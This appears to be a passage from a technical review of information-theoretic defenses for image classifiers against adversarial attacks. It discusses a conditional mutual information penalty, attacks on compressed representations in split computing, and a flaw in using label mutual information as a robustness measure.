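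In a thesis on defending networks against attacks, Tan (2024) proposes a more selective penalty, which makes output probabilities more alike for images of the same class and more distinct for images of different classes. The penalty is based on a robust version of conditional mutual information, and Tan proposes the same quantities as measures of robustness. This penalty comes closer to distinguishing useful from useless information than a limit on total information would.

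A narrow layer also limits information. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (2023) studies networks split between two machines, such as a phone and a server, with a compressed representation of the image passing between them. Attacks on the compressed representation succeeded 57% less often on average than attacks on the input. Both attacks targeted the same kind of network, so the result doesn't show that the compression protects against someone who alters the image.

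In the paper's theory, a bottleneck could help or hurt. A representation with fewer possible values makes the information easier to estimate from a limited training set, which should make the network more stable. But it can also discard evidence about the label and lower the network's best possible performance.

The paper also measures robustness by the mutual information between the true label and the network's answer, which is the same quantity as label information. This works if every attack lowers the information, as the paper assumes. The fixed-target attack on street numbers does not lower it, and a network that gave the assigned wrong answer to every image would count as perfectly robust.
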